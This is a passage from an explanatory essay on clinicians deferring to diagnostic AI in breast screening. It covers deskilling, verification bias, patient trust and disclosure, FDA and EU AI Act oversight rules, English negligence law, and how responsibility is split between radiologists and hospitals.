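Blind reading may harm some of the women in the sample. If the AI would have found 120 of the 150 cancers and the radiologists find 108, 12 more women a year go home with a missed cancer than if the service had followed the AI. The service could avoid this by showing the radiologists the AI's answer after the blind reading and before the decision, but then they would again expect help. It could also slip old mammograms with known outcomes into their daily work. This would put no patient at risk, and a set with many cancers would test each radiologist much faster, though somebody would have to prepare the images and make sure nobody recognised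 them.

Neither method would reveal cancers that both the AI and the radiologists miss. Testing a sample of the women whom both had cleared would reveal such cancers only if the sample was very large. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* gives an example with 500 people. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 91%. When the biopsy results are scaled up to all 500 people, it is about 57%. But that correction depends on the five patients who had disease despite a normal scan, and the true figure could be from about 40% to 80%. In breast screening, where about one in 1,000 of the women the AI clears has cancer, a sample of 40 would almost certainly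 include no cancers.

Follow-up provides a check that depends on neither the radiologist nor the AI, though it is slow and doesn't always show who made a mistake. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists looked back at the mammograms of 46 women whose cancers had appeared between screenings. They judged that 17% of the cancers had been missed and that 41% had not been visible. Follow-up finds more when patients also have other kinds of test. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* describes 18 cancers that screening had missed. The AI had marked the right place in only three of them. Nine of the 18 were found because the women were at high risk and also had MRI scans.

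When a model's predictions affect treatment, blind reading and follow-up are not enough to check it, because the treatment decision affects the outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials that randomly assign whole hospitals or teams to work with or without the model and compare how patients fare. They acknowledge that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

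### Can a skill be allowed to go?

Some doctors reply that losing a skill isn't necessarily bad. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as Budzyń's study, call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that if software reliably spots growths, an endoscopist can spend less effort scanning for them and more on seeing every part of the bowel and deciding what to do. They compare this with calculators and autopilots.

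They say the Polish study shows this reallocation already happening. But Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure where the doctors' attention went, and they found no gain in detection when the AI was on. In their reply to the letters, they call their work "hypothesis-generating", which is a fairer description of what it can support.

The comparison with calculators also assumes that somebody can tell when the tool is wrong. People can check a calculator with another calculator or with pencil and paper, and everyone agrees on the right answer. A radiologist who can no longer read mammograms can't check an AI's reading herself, and a second AI may share the first one's errors. She would also struggle when the software was unavailable, and the screening service would have fewer people able to do the blind readings needed to test a new version.

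Van de Sande and colleagues accept part of this. They say that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve the human abilities they need when automation fails or misleads. They recommend that hospitals measure performance separately with and without AI, and that clinicians regularly practise with it off. Separate measurement seems clearly worthwhile. Practice is less certain to help, because the Polish doctors were already doing almost half their colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. If they had lost attention rather than skill, doing more of them without AI might have made little difference.

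How much skill a hospital needs to preserve depends on how it discovers the AI's mistakes. If laboratory tests or later illness reliably reveal them in time to correct them, the hospital may not need every clinician to retain the skill. If clinicians catch most of the mistakes, it needs to keep people who can do that. Even if human review makes a good AI's answers worse, as some researchers claim, a hospital could let the AI decide and have a smaller group of radiologists audit it by reading mammograms without seeing its answers. They would have to read enough mammograms to stay good at it, and the hospital would have to pay them for readings that usually changed nothing.

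## Who answers for the decision, and what is the patient owed?

A clinician can be right to believe an AI's answer and still have other questions to settle before she acts on it. In the invented year described earlier, the AI flags 35 women whom the radiologist would clear, and 6 of them (17%) have cancer. Suppose the radiologist would recall 200 women whom the AI clears, and 4 of them (2%) have cancer. If her threshold for a recall is a 5% chance of cancer, she should follow the AI in both groups, recalling the 35 women and sending the 200 home.

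The radiologist could easily defend recalling the 35. Sending the 200 home would spare 196 healthy women further tests, but the other four would go home with cancers that a doctor had suspected. If one of those four later asked why, the radiologist would have to say that she saw something worrying but deferred to a machine whose result she can't explain. Given these figures, she was justified in believing that the woman probably didn't have cancer, but she still has to explain the decision, answer for the harm and respect what the woman would have chosen.

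### What she can tell the patient

The radiologist can tell a woman in the first group that she is being called back because the AI flagged her mammogram, and that about one in six women in her position turns out to have cancer. The radiologist can't tell her where the cancer might be or what it looks like. The AI's flag may still be enough reason for a recall, because the next tests should provide those details. It would be a weak reason for removing a breast, which is why Bjerring and Busch worried about their patient Mary.

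Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that patients are entitled to know when an AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, especially if it largely replaces a professional's judgement. They don't have to understand how it works, just as they don't have to understand how a drug works. English law also requires doctors to disclose "material" risks, those a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz thinks there may be such a risk if a hospital knows that its AI does badly for a group the patient belongs to. If nobody has tested the AI on that group, there may be nothing to disclose.

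That distinction could discourage testing. A hospital that checked its AI on women with breast implants and found a problem might have to warn them, while a hospital that never checked could stay silent.

### Can a patient trust a machine?

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on an AI but can't trust it. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say he trusts her. A man with a chronic illness does trust the GP who has looked after him for 15 years. On some philosophers' accounts, trusting someone means counting on her goodwill, or on her treating your interests as her own. On others, it means thinking she ought to do something and could be blamed for not trying. An AI has no motives and can't sensibly be blamed, so on either account people can rely on it but not trust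 it.

Hatherley accepts the argument that doctors must defer to an AI system that outperforms them. The patient would then depend on the AI's judgement, and would lose some of what makes the relationship with his doctor valuable. Little would be lost if the AI were like a thermometer, because the patient would still be trusting the doctor who reads it. Deferring to the AI could also do practical harm, because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to seek care, reveal sensitive information and keep to their treatment.

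The strongest reply is that a doctor can defer out of goodwill. If she follows a better source because she wants her patient to live, she has the motive that Hatherley thinks trust requires. The patient can trust her to choose the source carefully, to notice when it doesn't suit his case and to look after him if it is wrong. Patients already trust their doctors in a similar way when their treatment depends on a pathologist they never meet. A doctor who followed her own worse judgement to protect the relationship would serve her patient badly.

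Hatherley could rightly answer that the pathologist is a person with duties to the patient, but the people who build, test and buy an AI can have duties to patients too. Much of the patient's trust would have to be in institutions, a kind of trust Hatherley deliberately leaves aside. Women in breast screening often never meet the radiologist, so their trust is already mostly in institutions, and they would lose less than the man with the chronic illness.

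### What American patients chose

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Michigan State University tested what makes people accept medical AI, according to Wighton (2026), in *Medical AI*. In December 2024, 3,000 American adults each compared 12 imaginary clinic visits, in pairs, and chose one from each pair. In every visit, the clinic diagnosed a rash with an AI's help. The visits varied in six features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would choose a visit.

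According to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, an AI that performed at least as well as specialists raised that chance by up to 32.5%, and a clinician's presence raised it by 18.4%. The university doesn't say whether these are percentage points, which researchers usually use to report results of this kind. People also preferred AI with official approval or certification, and AI whose makers had used representative data. *Patient Trust in Medical AI* reports that national approval counted for more than certification by a local hospital.

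These figures show that respondents preferred to have a doctor nearby but cared more about the AI's performance. The university's headline overstates that preference by making it sound like a condition. Still, a rash is less frightening than a possible cancer, and respondents could take the AI's performance as given, whereas a real patient has to trust what someone else says about it. The university's list of features also doesn't include an explanation of the AI's answer, so the results don't show how much accuracy people would give up to get one.

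Some of the respondents probably liked having a clinician there because they assumed she would catch the AI's mistakes. If a screening service's policy is always to follow the AI, she won't catch them, and the service should tell patients so.

### When software escapes the FDA

American law treats a clinician's ability to check a recommendation as one of the conditions for leaving software unregulated. Since 2016, some decision-support software has not counted as a medical device, so the FDA doesn't oversee it as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

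- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
- It is meant to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

The radiologist's AI analyses images, so it fails the first condition and is a device, however well its output is explained. Software that recommends considering more frequent mammograms based on a woman's family history, genetic test and earlier results could be exempt, because it doesn't analyse the images.

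The fourth condition is the hardest to meet for a black box that uses only ordinary medical records. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed the algorithm, what data they used and how well it did in studies, even if the software is complex or proprietary. The maker of an opaque system could supply all of this. But the FDA also recommends giving the clinician enough information about the individual patient to review the basis of the recommendation, and says it helps to show how the software's logic applied to that patient. A risk score alone would probably not meet the condition. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet it either, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation.

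Failing these conditions doesn't make a system illegal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device and may require its maker to get clearance or approval before selling it. Roughly, the regulator can check the product when the clinician can't check its reasons. This seems sensible, since deferring means relying primarily on a recommendation, and software that invites deference ought to face outside testing. But the guidance covers which products the FDA oversees, not what a radiologist should do when she disagrees with an authorised one.

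Another American rule will make it harder for clinicians to learn about some of these tools. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the government is removing the "source attribute" and risk-management requirements for predictive tools in certified health-records software. Source attributes are details of how developers built and tested a tool. A large hospital could still demand these details in its contract, but a small clinic might lack the bargaining power.

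The FDA is also considering whether to judge some AI more the way hospitals judge clinicians. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Makers would first test a device's competence, then confirm that it works in real or realistic conditions, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, with clinicians reviewing samples of its work. These ideas are not yet even draft guidance. If the FDA adopted them, more of a device's track record would come from its use on patients, and the earliest patients would bear more of the risk.

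### Human oversight in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override their answers. The radiologist using a black box can learn its limits only from tests and past results.

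The Act also requires hospitals to monitor these systems and to keep the logs they generate for at least six months, as Berz notes. Six months is too short for breast screening, where it can take two years to discover that the AI missed a cancer. A service that deleted its logs after six months could not use them to check the AI's output for the patient whose cancer was missed.

Berz expected most of the Act's obligations to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk ones. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Medical devices probably fall under the later date, which is meant for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Those laws still apply in the meantime.

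### Would a court blame her?

In a negligence case, an English court asks whether the doctor acted reasonably, and a reasonable decision can turn out to be wrong. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. *Bolitho* (1997) added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to follow an AI's recommendations, and that better average performance would not create one. In her view, a duty could arise only if regulators had approved the system, a body such as NICE (which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies) had endorsed it, it suited the patient, and the doctor could understand in clinical terms the reasons for its recommendation. A doctor who then departed from the recommendation would have to justify doing so with evidence about the system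 or the patient, not just unease.

She argues that averages can mislead in two ways. An AI that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in question, and it may do worse for patients who are underrepresented in its training data. The first point fits awkwardly with English law, which generally holds doctors to a common standard of competence instead of adjusting it to each doctor's ability. The second is serious, but human doctors may also do worse for some groups, so a court would need to compare how the AI and doctors perform for the same group.

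Her demand for an understandable answer matters most for a black box. If the mammography system displays only the word "recall", then on Berz's view no track record could oblige the radiologist to follow it. Berz would accept heat maps and similar tools as meeting the demand, but acknowledges that they don't always improve people's judgement. In the skin cancer experiment described earlier, they didn't seem to help laypeople tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. A maker could therefore meet the demand with a heat map that left the radiologist no better able to judge the answer.

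Berz also thinks AI lacks standards as clear as those that let doctors rely on a drug without knowing the details of its trials. If AI had such standards, London's comparison with lithium would count against her demand for an explanation.

The radiologist could also face a claim for following the AI. Berz imagines a doctor who stops investigating because an AI wrongly reports no brain tumour. If the doctor used an endorsed system within its intended scope, she would ordinarily have acted reasonably. But it may be negligent to follow an answer that contradicts the clinical signs. When a patient's life is at stake, it may also be negligent to follow an answer with no discernible rationale without checking it by other means.

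A recall is a way of checking, so the radiologist takes little legal risk by following a flag. She takes more if she follows a "clear" against her own suspicion, even though 98% of the women in such cases are healthy. If she feared being sued, she would recall every woman whom she or the AI suspected. In the invented year, that would mean recalling 196 more healthy women to find four more cancers. A service might decide that this is worthwhile, but it should base that decision on the harms to the women, not on the radiologist's fear of a lawsuit.

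Good records would protect both sides. Berz thinks a court may draw conclusions against a hospital that did not keep a record of the AI's output and the clinician's response, particularly if it had a duty to do so. She cites a case in which the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably because an employer had not carried out compulsory noise measurements. The radiologist should write down her own reading, the AI's output and her reason for choosing between them.

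### Is this too much to ask of one clinician?

The American Medical Association wants physicians to stay involved, but W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor who worked on the Michigan survey, thinks regulators already ask too much of them. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument. Regulators test AI centrally and hospitals test it locally, but both rely on individual clinicians to catch the remaining errors. Most clinicians have neither the expertise nor the time, and they often fail to notice a biased model even when given tools meant to reveal the bias. Hospitals that can't afford their own testing depend on clinicians even more.

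In the short term, Price would give clinicians clear and limited tasks, with training and support. In the long term, he wants the FDA to evaluate how well AI performs with minimal oversight, and experts to audit random samples of its work. Systems that passed could bring care to places with few doctors.

In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists combined the AI's answers badly with their own, which supports his diagnosis. An unreliable human check can also do harm if makers and hospitals count on it and so test the AI less carefully.

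His long-term plan is harder to carry out than it sounds, because auditing screening mammograms takes skilled readers and very large samples. A system that helps where there is no specialist may still be a poor replacement for a good specialist, as with the device for diabetic eye disease.

Price and Berz agree that institutions should take over much of the burden, but they disagree about how much should remain with clinicians. Berz wants clinicians to be ready to justify each decision in reasons other people can understand, while Price doubts that they can properly oversee every recommendation. Price's view is more realistic for someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year, but Berz's suits a doctor like Mary's, who has one patient in front of him and a major operation to discuss.

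### Does the decision belong to the clinician or the hospital?

Some philosophers worry that AI will create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody had enough control over the system to answer for the harm it caused. In *Diffused responsibility*, Bleher and Braun (2022) suggest that the problem arises when several people could answer for the harm, because each may leave it to the others. Even without AI, a patient in a German hospital might hold the treating physician, the medical director, the hospital, or all of them responsible for a bad outcome. Bleher and Braun think a gap appears when institutions manage this overlapping responsibility badly.

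One way to assign responsibility is to make people answer for what they can know and control. A large screening service can learn far sooner than one radiologist how often the AI is right when it disagrees with a radiologist, and it can make demands of the AI's maker. So the service should decide in advance what happens when the AI flags a mammogram that the radiologist would clear, and answer for that rule. If the rule is to recall the woman, the radiologist can follow it without convincing herself that the woman has cancer. The radiologist would still answer for noticing a scar or an implant that makes the rule unsuitable, for recording her disagreement, and for what she tells the woman.

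The hospital has its own interests, though. Berz warns that relying on AI is riskier when its main purpose is to speed up work. A rule of accepting every "clear" would save radiologists a great deal of time, and the missed cancers might go unnoticed for years. A national screening programme or a body such as NICE would therefore be better placed than a single hospital to set the rule, and it should publish the results.

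Responsibility is harder to assign when a hospital builds its own AI, because the same institution makes the system, tests it and profits from it. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA head Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these systems should be regulated, but not under the rules for commercial devices.

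A rule about recalls also can't do much for a patient like Mary. Her doctor has to ask her whether she would accept losing both breasts to reduce her risk, because he can't learn that from the network's estimate, however accurate it is.
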